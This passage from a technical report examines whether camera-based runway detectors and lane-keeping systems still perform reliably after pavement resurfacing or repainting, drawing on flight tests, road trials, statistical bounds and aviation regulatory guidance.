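|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated day only | 59.0 | Not reported |
| Real and simulated day | 65.3 | Not reported |
| Simulated day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real, with simulated day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The detector trained only on real images lost 43 points at night. The day and night images show the same eight airports, so unfamiliar airports can't explain the drop. The runways kept their shape, but their colours and textures changed. The detector must therefore have depended heavily on appearance, and a correct outline was not enough for it to find the runway reliably.

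The drop at night is still a poor estimate of the effect of resurfacing. Darkness changes the look of the grass, buildings and sky as well as the runway, and rows of lights replace the visible surface. By day, a resurfaced runway has the same surroundings as before and still looks like a paved strip with white paint on it. The loss from resurfacing is probably much smaller, but it could exceed the drop at night, because lights make a runway's edges stand out in the dark, whereas new asphalt can be almost as dark as the grass beside it.

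The simulated images raised the night score to about 43, but it isn't clear how much of that gain came from the night scenes, because the images also added 180 airports and the team did not report a night score for a detector trained only on simulated daytime images. Adding real daytime images to the simulated day and night set raised the night score by only 0.2. This suggests that more footage of one condition may do little for another, so months of footage of an airport's old asphalt might not prepare a detector for the new surface.

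The daytime results are more reassuring, because a detector trained only on simulated runways scored about as well on real ones as a detector trained on real images. The change from simulated to real pavement therefore did little harm, although X-Plane images had worked badly as the only training source in *LARD 2.0*. But the detector trained on real images had been trained on only 19 airports, so its score was fairly easy to match. Chigot and colleagues also generated the labels for the real images automatically from GPS positions, which can shift the ground-truth boxes slightly and lower every score.

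### Tyre marks and fixed colour rules

Older line-finding software follows fixed rules, which makes it easier to see how rubber and worn paint cause errors. Ganeriwala and colleagues tried to adapt one such program, ALINA (Automated Line Identification and Notation Algorithm), from taxiways to runways. ALINA labels painted lines in video so people don't have to mark them by hand. It selects a region in the first frame, keeps that region for the whole video, uses colour to decide which pixels belong to a line, and traces those pixels. Its developers had validated it on 60,249 taxiway frames from three videos.

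Runway lines are white instead of yellow, so the team changed the colour thresholds and selected the region by hand. This helped only a little, and the program still missed parts of lines, labelled only one line of a pair, and mistook the horizon for a marking. The researchers blamed shadows, tyre marks, varying surface conditions and the different layout of runway markings, but did not measure how much each contributed.

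The reflectances used earlier for contrast show why a fixed threshold is unreliable. A threshold of 0.4 separates fresh paint (0.71) from old asphalt (0.16) but misses paint that is 80% covered in rubber (0.18). Lowering the threshold to 0.17 would detect that paint, but on a concrete runway it would also count the pavement (0.20 to 0.30) as a marking. A trained network can use shape and context as well as brightness, so it may not fail in the same way.

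To fix this, the team sorted the images before labelling them, using AssistNet, the runway-or-taxiway network described earlier. Taxiway images then go to ALINA, while runway images are meant for a separate labelling program that the team left to future work. AssistNet classified 99.5% of the validation images correctly, though it still made some errors where taxiway markings were faded or partly hidden.

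The remedy therefore avoids the runway problem without solving it. The 99.5% score is for telling two kinds of pavement apart, and the researchers do not say whether they used different airports for training and validation. Many of the images also come from aircraft on the ground or taking off, where a tyre mark fills far more of the picture than it would on approach.

### The Florida flight tests

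Balduzzi and colleagues tested a Daedalean prototype in flight more than five years ago, with FAA observers on board. Because of the tests' age and the use of a prototype, their failure rate is weak evidence about current systems. The tests remain useful because the researchers described individual failures and compared runways the network had trained on with ones it had not.

Over two flights, a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made 18 approaches to runways at Sebastian and Vero Beach. Each flight ended with a landing at Melbourne, Florida. The published list of runways gives their dimensions and marking type (visual, non-precision or precision), but not whether they are asphalt or concrete.

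| Runway | Training approaches | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Midday | Worked, with brief losses in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Midday | Worked on two approaches, gave no guidance on two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Low sun and glare | Worked, with a small distance and height error on one approach |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Dusk | Found the runway later as the light faded |
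| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Midday, then after sunset | Worked by day, did not find the runway in the dark |

Balduzzi and colleagues did not attribute any of these problems to pavement or paint. The losses in sharp turns happened because the onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. At Vero Beach the system also detected a parallel runway and could not consistently select the correct one. The distance error came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. The absence of reported pavement or paint problems is encouraging, but the tests covered a handful of surfaces on a single day, and none of those surfaces was known to be freshly resurfaced.

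Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. A river has no asphalt or white paint, so a long shape with two clear ends was apparently enough to trigger a detection. A detector that relies on shape might cope well with a new surface if the runway's edges stayed visible.

The system's stated conditions required a "fairly maintained" hard surface with a clearly visible centreline and number, but did not define "fairly maintained". The team also checked how well its data covered runway size, background, weather, season and the sun's position, and found too few images in poor weather, in deserts and on runways wider than 50 m. It did not list pavement age, pavement material or paint condition among these factors, so the check could not have revealed a shortage of images of new asphalt. A component for flagging unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched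 off during the flights.

### Familiar runways and new ones

The development data also show how the network depended on particular runways. The system's second network estimates the runway's geometry, including the distance in the image between the threshold and the point where the runway's edges converge. Balduzzi and colleagues tested an early version of this network on several kinds of real image. The network also estimated its own uncertainty. If those estimates were accurate, about 68% of its errors would be within one estimated standard deviation.

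| Test images | Median error, pixels | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames held back from training | 1.6 | 76% |
| New approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 80% |
| New approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 27% |

The median error was about ten times as large on unfamiliar runways as on the random frames. The network's uncertainty estimates were also far too low on the unfamiliar runways, so a system that relied on them would have accepted bad measurements. The researchers concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways.

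It isn't clear what the model had memorised. Resurfacing might do little harm if it had learned the surroundings or the runway's proportions, but could make a familiar runway almost as difficult as a new one if it had learned the look of the old pavement and paint. The poor result at Brno shows that training on a runway does not guarantee accuracy on the next approach to it, even without a known change to the surface.

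The researchers also blurred parts of the images to see what the network used. It was most sensitive to the runway's corners and lines and to the horizon. In nearly every case, blurring the runway increased the position error more than blurring everything else. Maintenance therefore changes the part of the image that most affects this network's position estimates. But blurring removes detail, while new asphalt and fresh paint can make some details sharper, so the errors from blurring can't be used to estimate the size of errors from maintenance.

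### Why more frames may not help

Camera footage can produce very large datasets with very little variety, because neighbouring frames show almost the same view of the same pavement. For the Florida tests, Balduzzi and colleagues recorded over 40 approaches on three two-hour data-collection flights. At six frames a second and about 90 seconds per approach, that gave them some 20,000 images.

The similarity can inflate test scores. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) divided *LARD*'s simulated images by runway because a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. The random frames in the table above could inflate scores in the same way, since some were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image.

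Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors stayed correlated for about three seconds. An approach of 90 seconds therefore contains about 30 independent measurements instead of 540, and the 20,000 Florida images contain about 1,200. These counts are still too high for studying maintenance, because the calculation first subtracts the average error of each approach. If new paint made the network misplace the threshold by three pixels throughout an approach, the subtraction would remove the whole effect.

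The uncertainty in an average error has two parts:

standard error = √(s² ÷ k + f² ÷ n)

Here s is how much the error typically varies between surface conditions, k is the number of conditions filmed, f is how much it varies between independent frames, and n is the number of those frames. If s is 1 pixel and f is 2 pixels, 1,200 independent frames of one surface give a standard error of 1.0 pixel, and filming more of the same surface would barely reduce it. The standard error falls to 0.49 pixels with only 100 independent frames spread over five surface conditions.

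If a team films a runway in March and returns in September after a resurfacing, the grass, sun and haze will have changed along with the pavement. Footage of a nearby runway that wasn't resurfaced could serve as a comparison.

Developers partly compensate for footage that lacks variety by altering images during training. Balduzzi and colleagues varied brightness, contrast, colour saturation and viewpoint, and turned their images into about 100 million training samples. But a change in brightness, like cloud, affects the runway and grass together. Fritsch and colleagues also added artificial shadows and blanked out parts of images. These methods change one area without changing the rest, but neither specifically reproduces new asphalt or worn paint.

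Collecting better footage need not take very much flying or labelling. A team could film 100 approaches to five runways, ten before and ten after each runway is resurfaced. At the rate of the Florida data flights, this would take about 15 hours of flying, plus the journeys between airports and the flights over unchanged runways. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs about 20 seconds to label a frame. Labelling every frame would take 300 hours, but labelling one frame every three seconds would take about 17 hours and lose little independent information.

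## Before-and-after studies of road markings and driver-assistance cameras

Lane-keeping cameras in ordinary cars detect white and yellow paint on asphalt and concrete. Road crews renew that paint regularly, and researchers can drive past a work site as often as their budget allows. Road trials have therefore tested the same cameras on the same stretch of pavement before and after maintenance, which the runway studies have not done.

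### The same cars before and after roadwork

Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, compared how well production cars found lane lines before, during and after roadwork. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, drove eight cars between June 2022 and January 2023. The team could not read data from the proprietary lane-keeping systems, so a camera filmed each car's dashboard, which shows whether the car has found the left and right lines. Researchers noted from the recordings when a car missed a line that was there, and discarded readings below 38 mph (61 km/h), where the systems may switch off. They also measured the markings' retroreflectivity, width and contrast with an instrument mounted on another vehicle.

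Much of the study did not go as planned. Painting was delayed until 2023 at six of the 16 sites, and the painting date was unknown at two more. Damaged or unclear recordings reduced the number of usable cars from eight to five, and no site had matching runs from all five. The results therefore compare each car only with itself, before and after painting. The table gives the percentage of readings in which the car failed to detect the left and right lines.

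| Road, car and light | Before (left / right) | Final paint pending | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 12, Vehicle 2, day | 11.4 / 12.4 | No run | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Route 12, Vehicle 5, night | 9.1 / 6.2 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 3.6 / 3.1 |
| Route 164, Vehicle 5, day | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 5.5 |
| Route 2A, Vehicle 1, day | 0 / 0.4, then 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.3 | 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Route 2A, Vehicle 3, night | 13.6 / 13.5 | No run | 21.1 / 13.8 |

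The Route 12 rows come from a 7.8 km stretch in Killingly and Putnam, which the researchers examined most closely. Retroreflectivity rose from 50–100 mcd/m²/lx to 150–200 on the centreline and 250–300 on the edge line. Contrast also improved, while the lines stayed about 7.6 cm wide. Both cars missed fewer lines after the work, although Vehicle 2 failed at one spot both times.

The other roads showed less improvement. Four sites, including Route 12, have data from all five cars at some stage, and they allow 16 comparisons of the same car in the same light. Averaged over the left and right lines, misses fell in seven comparisons, rose in six and stayed at zero in three. Five of the seven improvements were on Route 12, but one of those is doubtful because the later run is recorded as daytime, while the same car's runs on that date at the other three sites were all at night.

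Even the clearest improvement is based on little driving. The equipment took 20 readings a second, so Vehicle 2's misses on Route 12 added up to about 36 seconds before the work and eight seconds after it. The later run had about half as many usable readings, so the two runs may not cover quite the same road. The season also changed between runs. Sunlight flickering through roadside trees interrupted detection, particularly in Vehicle 5, and the earlier runs took place in June, when the trees were in leaf.

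New asphalt may explain part of the improvement. The site list labels this part of Route 12 "VIP", apparently Connecticut's Vendor-in-Place paving programme, so crews had probably resurfaced the road before painting it. At night, Vehicle 5 missed about 1% of lines in September, before the final paint, and over 3% in January, after it. Vehicle 2's night-time miss rates also fell before the final paint, from 8.2% and 8.9% to 0% and 0.9%. If the road had fresh asphalt and temporary lines by then, the dark surface may have helped more than the permanent markings. The researchers left these runs out of their comparison because they did not know when crews had put down the temporary lines.

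Shaon and colleagues found no apparent relationship between detection and retroreflectivity, width, colour or contrast, but the trial was too small and irregular to rule one out.

### How much repeat runs differ

Vehicle 5 drove Route 2A by day in June and August, both times before the final paint. Its left-line misses rose from 6.1% to 16.1%, while its right-line misses fell from 8.6% to 6.7%. The misses also happened in different places. The 10-point change on the left is larger than Vehicle 2's 6.5-point left-line improvement on Route 12, so one run before painting and one after can't separate the effect of paint from ordinary variation.

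Two results that differ by 10 points suggest a standard deviation of about 7 points between runs. With that much variation, a better trial would need roughly 16 runs before the work and 16 after it for an improvement of 5 points to reach twice its standard error. The left-line results at night, 8.4% and 4.8%, varied less, and with that variation three runs before and three after would be enough. Two runs give only a crude estimate of variation, but the large difference between 16 runs and three is a good reason to measure the variation before the work begins.

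Shaon and colleagues recommend collecting the first data in the year before construction and the later data at least six months after completion. Collecting both sets in the same season would remove the problem of the trees.

### Lines that are not lane markings

In one Connecticut recording, a car showed a left lane line where the road had no marking. The researchers assumed from the video that it had detected a joint in the pavement. In another, a car appeared to mistake a raised kerb for a line, with the grass behind it providing the contrast. The cars' manuals warn of similar mistakes, and the researchers' list of the systems' known limits includes mistaking repair lines and old markings for current ones.

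These recordings show that such errors happen, but not how often. The tally counted lines that a car missed, so a car whose system followed a joint with high confidence could have scored well. Runway tests have the same weakness if they record only whether the detector found a runway, not whether it placed the edges correctly.

Real markings can also mislead a car if they are meant for other traffic. In *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) drove cars through a section of Interstate 94 in Minnesota where traffic had to cross a dashed line and move right. A Tesla and a Toyota followed the solid edge line to the left, towards barriers, and the driver had to take over. The markings were already clear enough to track, so better paint would not necessarily have prevented the error, and might have made the cars more likely to follow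 the wrong line.

Carmakers have asked road agencies to reduce this kind of clutter. In a 2018 list cited by Pike and colleagues, a US industry alliance asked for fewer tar lines and concrete joints running parallel to the lane, and for protection against ghost markings. Pike and colleagues recommend 15 cm lines instead of 10 cm ones, partly because they expect wider paint to stand out better among joints and ghost markings, though they did not test this.

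### Restriping and marking design

Pike and colleagues also had one direct before-and-after case. While they were testing markings near Moorhead, Minnesota, a crew restriped a section of Interstate 94 with new lines of the same 10 cm width. The researchers had been recording that section with a Mobileye system, a camera and processor of a type common in production cars. The system reports its confidence in each line and how far ahead it can track the line.

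| Measure | Old paint | New paint |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, day | 0.9664 | 0.9695 |
| Confidence, night | 0.9686 | 0.9700 |
| Distance followed, day | 95.9 m | 94.1 m |
| Distance followed, night | 91.4 m | 97.2 m |

Confidence rose by about 0.003 in daylight, and the distances before and after were not statistically different. These results do not support the report's description of the improvement in detection as "substantial". Most of the system's confidence values were 0.96 or 0.97 whatever the marking, so the score had almost no room to rise. The old lines were evidently still good enough for this camera, so the case provides little evidence about badly worn paint.

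Tests of marking designs produced larger differences. Researchers laid out panels 3 m long on a closed course in Texas and measured how well a lane-detection program followed them. They also compared lines with and without black paint on a highway near Houston. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision and recall.

| Test | Designs compared | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course, day | Gaps of 9 m or 12 m | 0.72 or 0.66 |
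| Closed course, night | Gaps of 9 m or 12 m | 0.87 or 0.73 |
| Closed course, night | Retroreflectivity of about 1,200 or 90 | 0.82 or 0.79 |
| Closed course, day | Same materials, 15 cm or 10 cm wide | 0.66 or 0.71 |
| Highway, facing the sun | Plain white | 0.51 |
| Highway, facing the sun | White with a black border | 0.60 |
| Highway, facing the sun | White stripe, then a black stripe | 0.66 |

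The spacing of the stripes mattered more than their retroreflectivity, which differed about thirteenfold between the best and worst panels. Wider lines did worse by day, contrary to what the researchers expected. The highway result gives some support to the black borders that airports paint around markings on pale pavement. However, the three designs were on different stretches of road, so other differences could have affected the scores.

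At sites around Minneapolis, brighter markings did not raise the Mobileye system's confidence at night, but they did increase the distance at which it could follow a line. In the fitted relationship, that distance is about 11 m longer for a bright line with a grey level of 250, near the top of the scale, than for a dim one at 50. The team also drove four production cars through many of the sites, three that could steer themselves and one that only gave warnings. Different stripe patterns made no visible difference to how the cars drove, though some cars lost track of poor markings. MnDOT, the state transportation department that sponsored the research, said of the production cars that the system either worked or did not.

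The choice of measure matters because fading paint can shorten a camera's range well before the car stops detecting a line. A pass/fail test may show no effect until then.

### Which property matters most

The evidence that retroreflectivity affects detection is strongest at night. In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) photographed nine 100 m sections of German motorway by day, both dry and moist, and at night, both dry and wet. They used simple image measurements instead of a trained detector to see why a marking was easy or hard to find. One of the researchers works for a company in the road-marking industry.

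On white markings at night, retroreflectivity accounted for 76% to 91% of the variation in the camera's contrast between paint and road. By day, the standard measure of brightness did not reliably predict contrast, and smooth markings that measured brighter tended to have slightly lower contrast. The paint had probably already reached the brightest value the camera could record, so whiter paint made no difference. Some of the markings were worn, but even the lowest daytime reading, 124 mcd/m²/lx, was above the 104 at which German guidelines recommend renewal.

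Biermeier and colleagues also measured how easily a program could separate the edges of a marking from other edges on the road. They found the cutoff in edge strength that keeps 80% of the marking's edges, then the cutoff that rejects 99% of all other edges:

edge score = cutoff that keeps 80% of marking edges ÷ cutoff that rejects 99% of other edges

A score above 1 means a single cutoff can do both jobs. Smooth white markings averaged 22.5 on a dry night, 6.0 on a dry day and only 1.15 on a wet night, when reflections from signs added false edges.

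An asphalt patch on one section had strong edges by day but was invisible at night. A patch like this can lower the edge score even when the paint is unchanged, because it adds competing edges. An inspector who measured only the markings would miss the problem. Measuring contrast alone also misses blur. On wet nights the paint was brighter than the road, but its edges were less sharp than by day.

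Other researchers treat contrast as the most important factor, but disagree about how much a camera needs. Pike and colleagues cite one US study in which detection was usually reliable when the marking was at least 2.5 times as bright as the pavement, and another that recommended a ratio of 3. They also cite Scandinavian work in which a marking needed a daytime reading of at least 85 mcd/m²/lx and at least 5 mcd/m²/lx more than the road surface. A marking at 85 on a road at 80 would meet both requirements, although the ratio is only 1.06. The studies used different cameras and brightness measures, which may explain some of the disagreement.

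With the runway reflectances used earlier, fresh paint is about 7.9 times as bright as new asphalt and 4.4 times as bright as old asphalt, both above the 2.5 limit, but only 2.4 times as bright as new concrete. Badly worn paint is 3.2 times as bright as new asphalt and 1.8 times as bright as old asphalt. By this rule, resurfacing could bring worn markings back above the limit, while fresh markings on new concrete could fall below it unless they have a black border.

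In *Recommendations for Road Markings to Improve Machine Vision in Autonomous Driving*, Deegan and Jenkin (2026) warn that markings designed for people may fail automated systems in low light, in bad weather or when retroreflectivity is high. They name spatial characteristics, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity as the four critical design factors, and want new requirements to supplement the human-centred standards rather than replace them. Their warning is consistent with the German results if brighter paint helps a camera until the image overexposes. In older tests that Pike and colleagues review, detection ratings rose with retroreflectivity up to about 400, but the brightest panel measured 394, so the tests could not show whether the gain continues beyond that.

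### When a stored map no longer matches

Some vehicles compare sensor readings with a stored map. Shaon and colleagues left out Teslas and cars with General Motors' Super Cruise because those cars' stored road data could have biased the results. The Connecticut figures therefore don't show how a map would help or hinder a car after roadwork.

The effect of repainting or resurfacing depends on what the map contains. A map of lane positions stays correct if crews repaint the lines in the same places, but a map of surface texture or brightness is less likely to remain usable after resurfacing. To use a texture or brightness map, the software shifts the current image across the stored one to find the position where they match best. It can correct for a road that has become uniformly darker, but if new asphalt has covered the cracks, patches and tar lines, it has to rely on what remains, such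 as kerbs and paint. If crews have moved the paint, the best match may be in the wrong place.

Repainting causes a similar problem for maps made with lidar, which measures reflected laser light. In the German data, lidar contrast was about 1.5 for a smooth line with a retroreflectivity of 111 and 6.7 for a smooth line with a retroreflectivity of 531. New beads could therefore make a line's lidar readings differ considerably from the stored map, even where the line looked much the same in a daytime photograph.

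The landing systems described earlier store the coordinates of runway corners rather than a picture of the surface, which protects them from most of these problems. They are still vulnerable when markings are repainted in a different place.

### How far the road results apply to runways

Road and landing cameras can see markings at similar angles, but from very different distances. A windscreen camera 1.3 m above the road sees paint 25 m ahead at about 3 degrees, close to the angle of a standard approach. The Mobileye system followed lines 10 cm wide to about 90 m, whereas a landing system may need to find a runway from 6,000 m. Larger runway markings make up part of the difference. With the same camera, a threshold stripe 1.75 m wide looks as wide from about 1,550 m as a 10 cm lane line does from 90 m. Beyond about 1,550 m, road results provide little evidence about individual stripes.

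The best-supported finding is that retroreflectivity predicts what a car's camera detects at night. This is because the headlights are close to the camera, and retroreflectivity matters much less to a landing camera by day. An airport that used the German night results to set a repainting limit for daytime landing cameras would be measuring the wrong property.

Road trials may also exaggerate the effect of faded paint on finding a runway. A lane-keeping system may have nothing else to follow when the lane lines disappear, but a runway detector can still use the long edges of the pavement. The trials are more relevant to a network that locates the runway's corners from the threshold stripes or predicts the painted centreline. None of the trials tested anything like the rubber in a touchdown zone.

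Findings about false lines probably apply best to runways, because joints, repairs and old paint look similar on both kinds of pavement. Asphalt crews pave in long strips, which can leave joints parallel to the runway's edge. A network that identified one of these joints as the edge would underestimate the runway's width and overestimate the aircraft's distance. A driver can see such a mistake on the road and steer, but on an approach the error may appear only as a wrong distance, with a neat box still drawn around the runway.

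## Whether a validation result still holds after maintenance

A developer who tests a runway detector wants to know how it will do on images that nobody has tested. Learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies when trained models work on new data, can sometimes provide a guarantee. Balduzzi and colleagues give its typical form in their report on the Daedalean landing system:

probability that (E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

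| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E_in | Average error on the training images | The network misses 1% of runways |
| E_out | Average error over all the images the system could meet, weighted by how often each kind occurs | Unknown |
| ε | The gap to allow between the two | 0.5 percentage points |
| δ | The chance of having drawn an unlucky set of training images | 1 in 1,000 |

With these values, there is a better than 99.9% chance that the network misses fewer than 1.5% of runways in new images. More training images allow a smaller ε.

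For deep networks, formulas based on the model's complexity usually give an ε too large to be useful. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore used the errors on n images kept out of training:

ε = √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) ÷ √n

Here σ is the spread of the errors, and erf⁻¹ is a standard function that grows slowly as δ shrinks. The researchers divided each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty and assumed σ was below 5. For a million images and a δ of about one in 100 million, ε is only 0.029.

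The example optimistically assumed a million images, equal to 46 hours of filming at six frames a second. Allowing for the three-second correlation between errors leaves about 56,000 independent images, which raises ε to 0.12, still a small value. However, the researchers had left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. Collecting more images from the other runways would not have made the guarantee hold for that one.

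### The premise that resurfacing breaks

The guarantee applies only if the training images and later images come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of scenes in the same proportions. Balduzzi and colleagues call this assumption crucial.

Whether a validation result still holds after resurfacing depends on what the distribution covers. If it covers only the surfaces that existed when the developer filmed, resurfacing changes the distribution, and E_out describes images that the camera no longer receives. If it covers every runway at every stage of wear, one resurfacing barely changes it, because it already includes new asphalt. But E_out is then an average over all those runways, and it could be low even if the detector fails at the resurfaced runway.

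A standard result limits how much an error rate can change when the distribution does. Call the old distribution P and the new one Q. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of images. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The images on which a particular detector fails are one such set, so:

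|error rate under Q − error rate under P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

If the distance is 0.05, a miss rate of 1% can rise to at most 6%. For a single resurfaced runway, though, the distance is probably close to 1. If a simple brightness check could identify the surface correctly in 98% of images, half from before resurfacing and half from after, the distance would be at least 2 × 0.98 − 1, or 0.96. A miss rate of 1% could then rise to 97% without exceeding the bound.

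The detector may still work as well as before, because the bound treats any visible difference as potentially harmful, even one the detector ignores. If a network's output depended only on the positions of the long edges, the bound could compare the distributions of those positions instead, and resurfacing might hardly change them. The effect of resurfacing therefore depends on how much the particular network relies on the look of the surface, which has to be determined empirically.

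The bound also holds only if the same image still has the same correct answer. Repainting the threshold stripes 3 m from their old position violates this condition for a system that locates the runway corners from the paint, even if the new images look almost identical to the old ones.

### One runway in a hundred

Suppose a landing system serves 100 runways with equal traffic and misses the runway on 1% of approaches at each. One airport resurfaces, and the detector then misses 40% of approaches there. The average miss rate becomes:

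0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

Even if the detector missed the new surface every time, the average would be only 1.99%, which would still meet a developer's promise to keep it below 2%.

Monitoring the average is also a slow way to find the problem. With a long-run miss rate of 1%, the operator would need about 2,600 approaches across all the runways before a rise to 1.39% reached twice its standard error. Ten approaches to the resurfaced runway would usually be enough, because the chance of two or more misses is 95% at a miss rate of 40%, compared with about 0.4% at the old rate of 1%. Finding the problem this way requires records that identify the runway and someone to check each runway separately.

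Proving that a detector still works takes much longer than catching a gross failure. If the detector finds the runway on all of n independent approaches, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3 ÷ n for large n.

| Independent approaches without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
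| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred approaches without a miss therefore support a claim that the miss rate is no more than about 1%, and one miss among them would raise that limit to about 1.6%. At the rate of Daedalean's data-collection flights in Florida, 300 approaches would take about 45 hours of flying. Airliners that recorded images during normal landings could collect them faster. If equipped airliners made 60 landings a day, it would take five days.

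The upper limit on the failure rate is valid only if the trials are independent. At six frames a second, 300 frames last 50 seconds, which is less than one approach. A tester who counted them as 300 trials would report an upper limit of 1%, but a single successful approach supports a limit of only 95%. Even 300 separate approaches in one summer week provide little evidence about the same runway in winter.

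### Arguments for keeping the old result

The best-founded argument that a validation result still holds is geometric. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted the network's outputs to correspond to standardised runway features so that the system could work at any runway. They point out that if the lines the network draws on the image are visibly in the right place and the database is correct, the computed position will be correct however the network arrived at the lines. This remains true after resurfacing at the same width, and a person can check the lines on the screen during a few approaches.

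However, this protects only the steps after the network has found the runway's edges, and new asphalt could disturb how it finds them. A person checking the display also has to notice if a line follows the outer edge of a paved shoulder, and that mistake can look convincing from a distance.

A second argument is that training images of hundreds of runways already include new asphalt, so a resurfaced runway should be no harder for the detector than any other. I expect this is true if the training set is large enough, and the *LARD 2.0* detectors that handled images from an unfamiliar source give it some support.

 

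New surfaces are rare, so a dataset may include few or none. If airports resurface every 15 years and the asphalt looks new for one year, a random sample of 260 airports would include about 17 new surfaces. A random sample of 19 airports, the number covered by the real training images in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, would have a 27% chance of including none. Developers could check whether their images include new surfaces if they knew the age of the pavement, but the main datasets don't record it.

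Repainting alone is usually the safest kind of maintenance, because it returns worn markings to the standard shape and colour, unless the crew moves the markings or the camera overexposes them. New pavement can be riskier. The Daedalean system's operating limits allow markings of any colour that contrasts with the surface, but they also require the runway to stand out visibly from its background. On the reflectances used earlier, new asphalt increases the contrast between the markings and the surface but nearly removes the contrast between the runway and its background. A runway with flawless new markings could therefore fall outside the system's limits, but the exact point is unknown because the limits give no figure for contrast.

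### Arguments for testing again

The X-Plane results suggest that some detectors depend on surface texture, and a network with fixed weights can't adjust to a new surface in service. Balduzzi and colleagues stress that their system does not improve after several landings at an unfamiliar runway. If such a network fails on its first approach to new asphalt, it will probably keep failing until the surface weathers or the developer retrains it.

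Untested combinations of aircraft position and runway condition are a more general problem. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of permitted aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes to measure how well their images covered it, and found images in about 700. Adding three grades each of pavement brightness, paint condition and rubber deposits would increase the number of boxes to 27,000. If all the images showed the same grade of each, they would fill under 3% of the boxes.

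A detector that handles new asphalt at 1,000 m will probably handle it at 1,100 m, so a developer can reasonably skip testing some neighbouring distances. Skipping combinations of surface conditions is harder to justify, because the effects of new asphalt and new paint don't simply add up.

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images doesn't remove the need to retest after maintenance. Balduzzi and colleagues designed one that accepted about 96% of ordinary runway images at its chosen setting, and nearly 99% of the images it accepted were genuine. But the unfamiliar images in that test were mostly false detections that contained no runway, and a new surface on a real runway is a subtler change. The monitor might accept images of the new surface that the network processes poorly, or reject images that it processes well, which would make the system unavailable unnecessarily.

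The two sides disagree more about facts that a developer could establish than about theory. If the test set included surfaces like the new one, in similar combinations, and the detector did well when scored on them separately, there is a good case for keeping the result and confirming it with a few landing approaches. Without such evidence, the result applies only to the surface as it was before maintenance.

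### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators are still writing their rules for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on the subject in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, for applicants to use until formal rules exist. The paper covers the operational domain of the whole system and the operational design domain (ODD) of its machine-learning part. It lists the need for complete and representative data among the main challenges and includes Daedalean's landing system as a worked example.

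Turning an operational domain into an operational design domain (ODD) is the step that matters for maintenance. Nobody can test a phrase such as "paved runways in good condition" until it is defined as a range of pavement brightness and paint coverage. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on this kind of translation.

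The formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on November 10, 2025. According to EASA, it responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal provides guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until August 12. This issue extends to operations where the human user is remote or absent.

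EASA (2026) sets out its expectations most clearly in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA asks for evidence that a system performs safely within its declared operational domain, and for controls on how developers select and label data and keep it representative. It warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context, and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect falling performance and data drift (a form of distribution shift) after deployment.

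That last question applies well to a resurfaced runway. But these questions are meant for early discussions, and the conference paper doesn't set a maximum age for test images or list the events that require a new test. An applicant could answer with a plan to monitor average performance, which would overlook poor performance on one runway in a hundred.

Balduzzi and colleagues apply the quality requirements for aeronautical databases to their image datasets, including timeliness, which means that data must suit the period in which people will use them. Airports and data suppliers have a 28-day cycle for updating runway coordinates, but training and test images have no equivalent.

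In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing approval methods. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reports that the industry is interested in uses including image processing, and that one of the plan's seven principles is to use existing civil aviation processes. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that the FAA, unlike EASA, gives no dates for AI milestones. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA also planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development.

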